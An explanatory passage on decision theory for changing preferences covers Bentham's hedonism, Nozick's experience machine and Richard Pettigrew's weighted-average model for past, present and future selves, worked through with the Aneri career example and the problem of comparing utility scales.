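On Bentham's view, we don't have to choose between a person's earlier and later preferences, because we can add up how pleasant or painful each moment of her life is, whatever she wanted at the time. By this standard, Erik should refuse the trip because he won't enjoy it, and an addict gains little from a drug he craves but no longer likes.

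The classic objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in its tank could feel that she was writing a great novel. If only feelings matter, she should plug in for life, but many people would refuse. A hedonist can reply that their refusal shows only what they want, not what is good for them, and this reply is legitimate in a theory that separates the two. But he then has to tell someone who cares about really having friends, and not just about seeming to, that she would be better off with the illusion.

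Pettigrew's own solution is still based on preferences. He proposes that a person choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post on the problem, compares these selves to a group with the present self in charge. The present self may give her own values some extra weight, but she owes later selves some consideration because her decisions affect them. She may even owe something to earlier selves who made sacrifices for her.

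Take Pettigrew's example of Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than making her own decisions, so conservation, which mostly means following set procedures but leaves her some freedom, suits her well. Police work would leave her very little, and by her present values she would find it frustrating. But it would probably teach her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Let conservation be worth 10 to her, now and later. Police work is worth 4 by her present values and 11 by the values she would come to have. If w is the weight of her present self and 1 − w the weight of her future self, then

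conservation = 10

police = 4w + 11(1 − w) = 11 − 7w

With equal weights, police work scores 7.5, so she should choose conservation. Police work scores higher only if her present self's weight is below about 0.14.

But the utilities of two different selves may not be on the same scale. In expected utility theory, doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change her preferences. If we double the future police officer's utilities, police work is worth 22 to her instead of 11. With equal weights, police work then scores 13 and beats conservation, although neither self's preferences have changed.

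Pettigrew devotes a chapter to finding a common scale. One rule he considers is the Zero-One Rule, which gives each self's best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a 0. But suppose Aneri cares passionately about her work now, but would be content with almost any job once she became a police officer. The rule would stretch the officer's mild preferences to the same range as her present ones.
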